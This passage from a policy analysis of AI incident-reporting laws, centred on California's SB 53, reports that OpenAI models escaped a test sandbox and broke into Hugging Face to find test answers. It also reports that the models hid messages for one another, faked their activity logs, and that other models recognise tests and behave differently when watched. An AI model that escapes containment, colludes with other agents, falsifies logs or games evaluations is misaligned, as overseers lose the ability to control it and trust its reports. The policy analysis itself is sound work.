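Liability rules also affect a company's incentive to test. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the required care pays nothing for harm, so the incentive to avoid testing remains. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so customers no longer worry about the risk and a duty to disclose does not affect testing. But strict liability may do little about an AI catastrophe whose damages exceed everything the developer owns. In Friehe and Schulte's *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product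 liability*, a company that must also get its product approved may test too much under full or partial liability, and may test too little if it is only partly liable.

A 2026 article by Friehe and Schulte compares mandatory and voluntary disclosure, with attention to observability, product liability and correlation between the risks of different products. Observability could matter because, in the example above, customers who could see which developers had tested would infer a bad result from silence. A developer would then earn nothing after a bad result, just as it would under a duty to disclose, so it would have no reason to test. California and New York make testing partly visible by requiring developers to publish their methods, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise fewer tests.

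Research on other markets also suggests that disclosure mandates can discourage information gathering. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) studies companies that can investigate their suppliers. It finds that when a company doesn't already know what harm its supplier does, the market learns most if the investigation is hidden and disclosure is voluntary. *The Value of Silence* (Dari-Mattiacci, Onderstal and colleagues, 2025) finds that default contract rules allowing silence preserve buyers' incentive to become informed, while disclosure rules do not.

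### What a duty to test can and cannot fix

Companies that must test their products can't choose to stay ignorant of the risks. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require companies to disclose the results. But they doubt it can, because officials don't know enough about which tests are worthwhile. For example, American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

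An AI law could have similar gaps. If it required a fixed set of hacking tasks, developers would run those and might avoid testing for related abilities. The problem is probably worst for questions such as whether a model deceives its overseers, because a good result does little to help developers sell the model and they might have to report a bad one.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

Competitors also read safety reports. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can either publish a warning or stay silent. The warning proves that the danger is real but does not reveal how advanced the laboratory's research is. Defenders respond to it, for example by repairing vulnerable software, which makes an accident less likely. A rival then decides whether to bring forward its next investment. Doing so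 would make an accident more likely. Both the laboratory and its rival lose if there is an accident.

The warning confirms a danger, which makes rushing riskier for the rival. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning is also evidence that the laboratory is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and the rival gains from speeding up if it thinks the laboratory has a more than 60% chance of being advanced. It would therefore always speed up after learning of a dangerous finding chosen at random.

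An advanced laboratory loses more than a less advanced one when a rival speeds up, so it is less likely to publish a voluntary warning. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so few advanced laboratories would publish one that the rival would no longer benefit from speeding up. In equilibrium, a laboratory that publishes a warning has a 60% chance of being advanced, and the rival speeds up only some of the time.

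The table uses Ding's numbers, with an accident risk of 3.6% before any warnings. The last two rows apply the same numbers to a legal duty, assuming that laboratories test as much as before and that confidential reports never leak. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, so each does two-thirds as much to prevent accidents as a public warning.

| Reporting arrangement | Dangerous findings reported | Chance that a rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
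|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no reward | 4% | 11% | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, best reward | 13% | 38% | −0.04 |
| Voluntary, larger reward | 21% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, very large reward | 38% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Voluntary, larger reward, with a confidential option | 32% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Compulsory publication | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory confidential reporting | 100% | No public warnings | −0.40 |

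Rewarding warnings helps up to a point, after which faster competition does more harm than the extra warnings prevent. A confidential option helps because advanced laboratories can warn defenders without alerting rivals. Ding proves that unrewarded voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in the model, because a laboratory that shares the harm from an accident would not issue a warning that made one more likely. A mandate removes that choice, so warnings are no longer guaranteed to reduce the risk.

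Ding recommends limiting rewards and pairing public warnings with compulsory, confidential test records held by an oversight body or outside evaluator. Those records would show what developers were not publishing. Officials should also watch what rivals do, because the race can speed up even if the quality of published warnings stays the same.

These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence that real rivals behave this way. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but that programme had begun in February. Ding says public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did say it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing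 rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That shows OpenAI reacted to news of progress, though the news wasn't a safety warning.

Bad news about a product can also slow an industry down. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released 6 million previously withheld reports of harm from medical devices. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%, mainly because companies reacted to information about competitors' products. A device failure suggests that a line of work is less promising than it looked, but a report that a model found thousands of software flaws also shows that the work succeeded. AI incident reports could therefore slow development or encourage it, depending on what they describe.

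### Complying without informing

A developer can satisfy a reporting duty and still tell officials little, because its own staff first decide whether an event meets the legal definition. Suppose narrow readings of that definition cut the hypothetical reporting regime's detection rate from 70% to 40% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%. The reports would then be worth $1.55 billion instead of $2.6 billion. Some narrowing would be harmless, because halving the false-alarm rate offsets a drop of nine percentage points in the detection rate.

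A developer more worried about penalties for omission might report everything. If detection stayed at 70% but false alarms rose to 30%, the regime would be worth only $0.8 billion. Long risk assessments can cause the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that SB 53 and the EU rules call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, and that experts don't agree on which methods are state of the art. A developer could therefore file a hundred pages of description without a figure that officials could check or compare with another company's.

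Lawyers will also prefer vague statements to precise ones that might turn out to be false. Caution can also affect which research gets done. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) gives an example of a manager who must disclose everything and so drops one of two projects she would otherwise have tried. An AI safety team might likewise avoid an experiment likely to produce an alarming result that is hard to interpret.

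Finally, a developer may not report. If a report would bring it $50 million in lawsuits and lost sales, a $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile even if the state was certain to find out. The greater damage from a discovered cover-up might persuade the developer to report. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models the effects of liability for concealment on listed companies. In the model, the risk of being sued for hiding bad news crowds out disclosure of good news, but stricter law may still be an efficient way to get more information to investors.

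### What developers hesitate to reveal about internal use

These pressures are strong for models that developers use internally, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosures that could fill the quarterly summaries SB 53 requires, including the tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews.

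They expect developers to be reluctant to report several items. The share of computing power devoted to internal models could reveal research strategy or a new training run. Disclosing a large shift towards internal use could push competitors to automate their own research faster, which is close to Ding's mechanism. Descriptions of tasks could reveal valuable working methods, and details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. Admitting that models work for days with little supervision could attract regulators' attention.

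For most of these problems, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries, delaying publication, or giving details only to regulators and to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. They concede that none of this protects a developer from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, but answer that developers themselves benefit from finding worrying practices early. That is true when the developer wants to fix the practice, but less convincing when the practice gives the company an advantage, such as letting models work unsupervised because human review is slow.

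### Remedies and their costs

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly. One useful version gives the company time to repair a problem before the report becomes public. Suppose a developer in the earlier example could make a dangerous model safe for $200 million and convince customers it had done so. Testing would bring an average of $980 million, compared with $900 million without it, so developers would pay the $20 million for testing even under a duty to disclose. However, users remain exposed during the repair, and some flaws can't be repaired.

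A broader safe harbour that cancelled liability for the harm itself would remove one of the best reasons for developers to look for danger. Legislators could instead waive fines for developers that report promptly and still let injured people sue. Safe harbours also count as rewards in Ding's model, so an overly generous one could encourage public warnings that speed up rivals more than they protect anyone.

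Confidentiality keeps a developer's report from customers and rivals, but it also prevents the public from checking the report or putting pressure on the company. And it preserves the incentive to test only while the report has no visible consequences. If the regulator in the example learned in confidence about the five dangerous models and openly restricted them, customers would know which they were, and developers would again be better off not testing. Confidential reports are therefore better for informing a later rule for the whole industry than for triggering action against the company that reported. Even then, with so few frontier developers, each would know that its own reports might change the decision.

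Whistleblower protection makes it riskier to hide a result or to read a definition too narrowly. But Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* shows that a seller may test less if it fears that an employee will leak a bad result. It may also test more in secret, so that it can fix or drop a harmful product before anyone notices. Whistleblower protection is safer when combined with a duty to test, because the company then can't avoid a leak by not testing.

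Audits address both the tests that developers skip and the reports that mislead. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and a company that resents a compulsory audit may help much less. Audits also take money and staff time, and they increase the risk of theft by giving more people access to valuable secrets. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

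A private auditor can't easily establish what a company knows but hasn't recorded. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state has an advantage here, because it can demand documents and question people under oath. An audit law would be stronger if the agency could choose some of the tests, change them without notice, and demand documents and sworn testimony when an auditor's findings didn't match the developer's reports.

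## Specifying what must be reported: California's first year

An incident-reporting law needs a trigger that defines which events a developer must report. The trigger should be broad enough to catch real dangers but not so broad that it swamps officials with harmless events. The trigger in California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, the law's seventh month, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

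### Choices in a reporting trigger

A law can require reports only of actual harm, or also of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The US Chemical Safety Board uses the narrower rule, giving plant operators eight hours to report an accidental release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The board received 46 reports in one three-month period, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. Chemical plants have enough serious accidents for investigators to learn from those alone. Deaths caused by a frontier model are likely to be much rarer, so a similar rule could produce no reports for years, and the first might describe the catastrophe the law was meant to help prevent.

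The table below compares reporting triggers for the hypothetical regulator used earlier, with a 10% chance of a $60 billion loss and a rule that costs $10 billion. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented. Near misses give earlier warning, so the table assumes that 10% of the loss comes too early to prevent if they trigger reports, compared with 50% if officials wait for injuries.

| What developers must report | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Value of the reports |
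|---|---|---|---|
| **Deaths and injuries only** | 20% | 1% | $0.31 billion |
| **Any escape from a test environment or break-in elsewhere** | 60% | 8% | $1.92 billion |
| **Any unexpected behaviour** | 90% | 45% | $0 |
| **Any unexpected behaviour, with officials checking each report** | 81% | 9% | $2.75 billion |

The broadest trigger has no value by itself because it produces too many false alarms for officials to act on its reports. It becomes the most valuable trigger if staff can dismiss four-fifths of the false alarms while losing only a tenth of the true ones. In their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues list how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. A legislature that won't pay for staff to do this sorting should choose the narrower near-miss trigger.

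Governments are more likely to respond to actual harm than to near misses. But even if officials acted after every injury and after only 30% of near misses, near-miss reports would be worth $0.58 billion, compared with $0.31 billion for injury reports.

Legislators must also decide whether to cover internal use. Developers test their strongest models internally before selling them, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, so a reporting rule limited to public products would miss some of the most important warnings. But covering internal use brings more false alarms, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose.

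One workable rule is to require a report when a model's actions had unauthorised effects outside the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an example from April 2026, when a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. Under this rule, Anthropic would not have to report the escape that the researcher requested, but would have to report the unrequested internet access.

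A short deadline lets officials act sooner, but a developer that reports before it understands an event will raise more false alarms. The EU code addresses this with a quick first report and a later root cause analysis. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives little protection when a developer monitors its models badly, since the developer may discover the incident late or never.

More detail mainly helps officials separate true alarms from false ones. SB 53 does not require developers to report when staff first noticed a warning sign or which safeguards failed.

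Finally, a report has to reach somebody who can use it. The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces allows the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to forward an incident report to the legislature, the governor or federal officials, but does not require either to do so. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. If neither forwards a report, the legislature is no better informed than if the event had not triggered one.

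### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and tools, announced that it had stopped an intrusion in which an automated attacker carried out more than 17,000 actions in its systems within hours. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. According to KQED, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safeguards off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to public software libraries, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

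On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Pho (2026) quotes the testimony in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office also told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". It is reasonable to worry about false alarms, but an AI system breaking into another company without instructions is not a routine cybersecurity incident.

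Nobody had been killed or injured, so only SB 53's clause on deception could have applied. LawAI calls it "far from clear" whether that clause did apply. Outside investigators found that the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. This supports a duty to report, because it looks like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring.

The clause excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which counts against a duty to report. KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test, but it may not, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. The clause also requires that the deception show a materially higher catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That requirement would give OpenAI a better defence, since a break-in at one software company could be alarming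 without meeting it. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws leave the same doubt.

An earlier report might have prevented the attack. Mission Local says OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. If a near-miss trigger had covered that activity, California's 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-June at the latest, before the period that the outside investigators studied, which began on 26 June. But the signs in May may not have been serious enough to report, and officials might not have known what to do about them.

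Most of the detailed evidence came from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. OpenAI staff described more of the episode at a security conference in August, according to Fortune (2026). Late that month, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own account. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working without supervision) had found a hidden message board, and 700 had joined the attack.

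OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity. The investigators agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and repaired them. The public therefore learned a good deal about the models' behaviour but little about the company's. A legislator deciding whether to require stronger safeguards would have needed both. A law could have required OpenAI to report the missing information, but the short report that SB 53 requires would not have included it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation.

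### From OpenAI's request to the November report

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks. Eighteen days later, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough computing power, so a developer could argue that the law does not yet cover an unfinished model.

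OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of an incident, covering behaviour by a model that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. The word "could" means the definition includes near misses, but it applies only to threats to outsiders' data. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. That escape probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a model that deceived its own developer without affecting another company. The definition would help officials writing cybersecurity rules more than those worried about losing control of a model.

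On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he asked how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty. He also asked for advice on independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and on a kill switch. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposal to place independent evaluators inside the companies.

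The state published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California summarised them as follows:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers should report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
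- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The July attack most directly supports the proposals for wider reporting and better containment, since reporting and containment both failed. It is weaker evidence for a shutdown power, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and nobody can order the shutdown of a model they have not identified. The attack had little to do with self-improvement, and the state's case for a cap rests on a separate concern, that companies are increasingly using AI to build new AI.

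Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An early proposal would tie reports to a decision more closely than SB 53 does. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill from Bonta and Senator Josh Becker that would require the five fastest-moving developers to produce monthly safety reports, which independent experts would verify. Every three months, the Office of Emergency Services would adjust limits on the computing power these developers could devote to self-improvement. If the office used the reports to set those limits, each report could affect a decision within weeks.

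### How much the information changed

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included audits and a shutdown requirement, partly because he thought the evidence was too thin. About two months after OpenAI's disclosure, he was asking his agencies how to introduce similar measures. New information can evidently change AI policy quickly, and a 30% response probability may be too low for a dramatic public event. But SB 53's mandatory incident channel supplied none of that information.

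The hack was one of several influences on the governor. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The governor has changed his position, but the legislature has not yet enacted the November recommendations.

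A report under SB 53 might not have had the same effect. If the July attack had met the law's definition, OpenAI would have filed a confidential report that journalists could not request. Without voluntary disclosure, the public might first have learned of the attack in 2027, as part of an anonymized total. Hugging Face's announcement and the details that followed gave legislators something to question officials about. A better law could require a confidential report immediately and a public account once the developer has fixed the security flaws.

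Mandatory reporting matters most for incidents that companies would otherwise hide. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures. Outsiders could not tell whether other developers had better controls or were less open.

By early December 2026, California had not published a count of the incident reports it had received. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. A total of zero would be hard to interpret. Mission Local reports that the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even with full compliance, if the reporting trigger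 detected 20% of hazards and had a 1% false-alarm rate, a regulator who began with a 10% estimate of the danger would lower it only to 8.2% after a year without reports. The summary would be more informative if developers also had to disclose how many events they had considered and decided not to report.

The incident also shows a possible downside of gathering evidence before acting. Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". Both are judgements about a law that never took effect. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

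Each year the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in July, so the law has no routine procedure for reviewing it.

### What other parts of SB 53 contributed

The duty to publish and follow a safety framework led to a public dispute within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

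OpenAI had rated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

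OpenAI denied breaking the law, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Even without a ruling, legislators learned that a company that writes its own rules can also interpret them after a model crosses one of its thresholds. This is directly relevant to whether the state should set baseline standards, as the November report recommended. An outside group could raise the issue because the framework and safety report were public.

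SB 53 deserves only part of the credit for this. OpenAI had published a framework before the law required one, and the Midas Project could have complained about a broken promise without the law. The law added the possibility of a fine and gave OpenAI a reason to defend its interpretation carefully. There is no clear evidence that the complaint influenced the November recommendations. The break-in by later OpenAI models makes the question of when such safeguards apply look less technical than it did in February, though it does not prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

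The value of the law's confidential parts is harder to judge. OpenAI should have sent the Office of Emergency Services at least one quarterly summary of its internal-use risks before July, unless it had chosen a different schedule. Outsiders can't see whether any such summary mentioned the possibility of a model escaping during a test. If one did, the office had a warning and made no visible use of it; otherwise, the assessments missed an important danger. The legislature could ask the office which happened without making the summary public.

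SB 53 also requires the state to accept incident reports from the public, although the office does not have to review them. These reports could reveal some incidents that developers' monitoring misses, since a victim may notice an attack first. Hugging Face did notice first, but it didn't know whose models were responsible. With a report from Hugging Face, the office could have asked every large developer to check its logs, but the law gives the office no explicit power to demand an answer.

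### When a model recognises a test

Officials also rely on evaluations, which have their own detection and false-alarm rates. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI decided not to add safeguards partly because tests found no long-range autonomy. The company said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and used indirect tests instead. A clean result from an indirect test is weaker evidence that the ability is absent than a clean result from a direct test.

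Tests of a model's intentions have a further weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognizes signs of a possible test than it would in ordinary use. Model outputs during evaluations sometimes include remarks that the situation may be a test.

Suppose a test has the 70% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate used earlier. A pass then lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 3.6%. If half the dangerous models that would have failed instead recognise the test and behave well, the detection rate falls to 35%, and a pass lowers the probability only to 7.4%. The test's value to the earlier regulator, who faces a possible $60 billion loss, falls from $2.6 billion to $0.85 billion.

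Test results can mislead if a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. If it classifies situations as likely tests just as often in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both, and its test results would remain informative. Developers should therefore report how often a model classifies a situation as a likely test, both during evaluations and in samples of real use, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

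A model that recognises a test does not always behave well. OpenAI's models searched for the answers to their test, so they evidently recognised it as one, yet they still broke into another company. That test measured hacking skill, so hacking was the way to score well. A model optimising for a high score on an alignment test would behave well during the test, and could pass while remaining dangerous. Incident reports from real use can reveal problems that such a model does not show in testing, if the reporting trigger covers near misses.

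## Comparing the information benefit with direct risk reduction

A reporting duty can make models safer even if government never acts on the reports. The larger this direct benefit is, the stronger the case for justifying the duty by risk reduction rather than by the value of the information. Most evidence about the direct benefit comes from older disclosure laws on pollution and drinking water.

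### How a reporting duty can change conduct

Some companies have to measure a danger before they can report it. According to *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), American rules on toxic pollution forced companies to track and total what their plants released, often for the first time, and companies may change their practices because of what they learn. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research on chemical companies that cut pollution before the public or the press reacted. The quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires could have this effect on a developer that had never measured how long its models work without supervision.

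Publicity works through outsiders, such as investors who may sell shares in a company with a bad record and neighbours or campaigners who may press it to improve. This pressure is weaker for AI because many potential victims are not the developer's customers.

A published promise also gives a company's own lawyers something to enforce. In *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker report on interviews with 20 people who had worked on disclosures for American mutual funds. The interviewees accepted that few ordinary investors read a fund's prospectus, but they said it let lawyers rein in a manager who strayed from the stated strategy, and that revising it each year made the fund compare its description with its practice. SB 53 makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk illegal, so a lawyer at an AI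 company could use a safety framework in the same way. But people who produce disclosures for a living may overrate them, and Lytton and Tucker say the effect depends on credible enforcement and the threat of lawsuits.

Finally, reports let other people take precautions. Households can buy bottled water after a report of problems with their supply. After OpenAI described how its models escaped from their test environment, other developers could check their own environments for the same weakness.

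### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1987, American factories with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their releases of each listed toxic chemical that they make or use above a threshold amount. EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994 (Bui, 2005, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*). They continued to fall, and EPA's *TRI National Analysis* (2025) reports a 54% decline over 25 years in which the economy grew by 75%.

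These figures are weaker evidence that disclosure reduces risk directly than they seem, even though the inventory set no emissions limits that could explain them. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers cannot compare trends before and after the law. The reports are also not very reliable, because companies estimate their own releases. *Full Disclosure* notes that a new estimating method sometimes produced a sudden drop in reported releases that did not necessarily reflect less pollution.

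Reporting thresholds also create false improvements in the data. A plant that reduces its use of a chemical from just above the threshold to just below it can stop reporting, so its remaining pollution disappears from the data. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that this kind of non-reporting could account for up to 40% of the reported fall in Massachusetts. If the full 40% applied nationally, a reported fall of 45% would be a real fall of about 27%. The national total is also a poor guide to the average factory. Releases fell by 21% between 2013 and 2022, mainly because metal mines disposed of less waste on land, according to EPA's *Trends in Releases*.

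Plants could also have switched from listed chemicals to unlisted ones that were just as harmful. Bui looked for this at oil refineries and found no evidence of it. The refineries had become substantially cleaner, but much of the improvement seemed to be a by-product of other, existing laws on ordinary air pollutants. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants.

Bui also did not find good evidence of pressure from investors. After correcting an error in earlier studies, Bui found no significant fall in oil companies' share prices when EPA released the data. Those studies had concluded that heavy polluters' share prices fell, but they wrongly treated the prices as independent of one another, even though EPA released every company's data on the same day.

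She concludes that if the inventory did cause companies to clean up, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data to regulate toxic chemicals more strictly. Refineries in states with targets for cutting toxic releases polluted significantly less per unit of output than refineries elsewhere. This is the information benefit, because officials learned something and then changed the rules. Her study covers only one industry, but it suggests that the best-known success of disclosure may be weaker evidence for direct risk reduction than supporters of disclosure assume.

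### Better evidence from drinking water

A 1996 American law on drinking water makes the direct effect of disclosure easier to isolate. Water systems had already been reporting breaches of health standards to EPA for years. The law made them tell their customers too, in a yearly report that first covered 1998. Systems serving more than 500 people had to publish the report, while smaller ones only had to supply it on request. Because regulators already had the information, any improvement was probably a direct effect of the duty to inform customers.

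Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used records from 46,900 water systems between 1990 and 2001. They matched each system above the 500-person threshold with a similar one below it, and compared how violations changed in the two groups once disclosure began. The duty to publish reduced health violations by about 0.039 per system per year, a fall of about 33% from the earlier average of 0.119. The reduction appeared immediately and lasted until the data ended. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the law had begun in any year from 1994 to 1997, which suggests that the two groups had been following similar trends.

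Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the improvement is that operators learned from measuring and reporting their performance and then improved their procedures, but they had no data on what operators did. Customers probably did not cause the improvement, because water systems are local monopolies, people drink very little of the water they buy, and the effect was not consistently linked to customers' income, race or politics.

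The result has weaknesses. Baker and colleagues could no longer detect an effect when they excluded systems serving more than 10,000 people and controlled flexibly for size, so the larger systems may account for much of it. An earlier study in Massachusetts also found that some systems sampled their water strategically to avoid finding violations, and Baker and colleagues could not tell from the national data whether systems elsewhere did the same.

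The effect may also be smaller for AI. The water law publicised breaches of binding standards that operators generally knew how to meet. California and New York let each developer write its own standard, and nobody has a proven way to ensure that a model will not evade control.

### When disclosure works

Fung, Graham and Weil studied many disclosure policies and concluded that success requires what they call an "action cycle". People must notice the information, understand it and change their choices. The company must then notice the change and respond in a way that serves the policy's purpose. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, examined eight major policies and argued that disclosure works only when both sides build the information into their everyday decisions. With restaurant hygiene grades, for example, a diner sees the grade at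 the door and can walk to another restaurant, and the owner notices the empty tables.

Weil and his co-authors also say that disclosure is a poor choice when experts have not agreed on a measure, when officials cannot communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency lacks the capacity to run the system. A ban may be better if uneven responses to disclosure would leave people facing an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. Catastrophic risk from AI arguably meets all of these conditions, so even disclosure experts who are sympathetic to it give little reason to rely on it alone.

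The best-known critics, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), go further. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they reviewed research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose". Disclosure works only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it honestly, and people read it, understand it and use it well. Each step can fail, and every new warning competes with the previous ones for attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that very simple information can work, and also cite restaurant grades as an example.

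They mainly criticize standard information given to ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision. The intended readers of AI safety reports are mostly officials, researchers and journalists, so the problem of unread small print matters less. The law professor Eric Orts replied to them in *Defending Disclosure*, published in The Regulatory Review. One of his examples is closer to AI because the reader is an expert. American law requires the most important financial institutions to report to the Federal Reserve. Orts also points out that having to report can lead a company to examine itself. The water study supports this, since the improvement it found did not seem to depend on anyone reading the reports.

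Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that legislators who have passed a disclosure law may consider the problem solved and avoid the harder work of writing a more effective one. This objection applies fully to AI, and an analyst should count it as a drawback of the mandate.

### Three gaps in AI disclosure laws

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), including Rishi Bommasani of the California report, apply this research to laws that make developers describe their training data. They identify three gaps.

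The specification gap is the difference between what a law aims to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to say whether their data include personal information. But it does not require them to provide a way to search the dataset, which someone would need to find out whether a model learned from her data.

Weak enforcement can leave a gap between what disclosure laws require and what companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the general consumer law that applies instead allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Honest disclosure might expose a developer to an expensive copyright lawsuit, so breaking the law could be cheaper. Nutrition labels, which many people take as a model for AI disclosure, have the same problem. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it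 sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the agency won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

Accurate disclosure does not always lead to better conduct. If every good model has learned from similar data, customers who object to a model's training data have no good alternative. Companies can also change the label instead of the product. After the United States required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little.

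SB 53 has a smaller enforcement gap than AB 2013 because it names an enforcer and sets larger fines, but the Hugging Face attack exposed a clear specification gap in SB 53. Shen and colleagues recommend narrowing the impact gap by designing disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits that can interpret them, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's framework.

### Which benefit is larger

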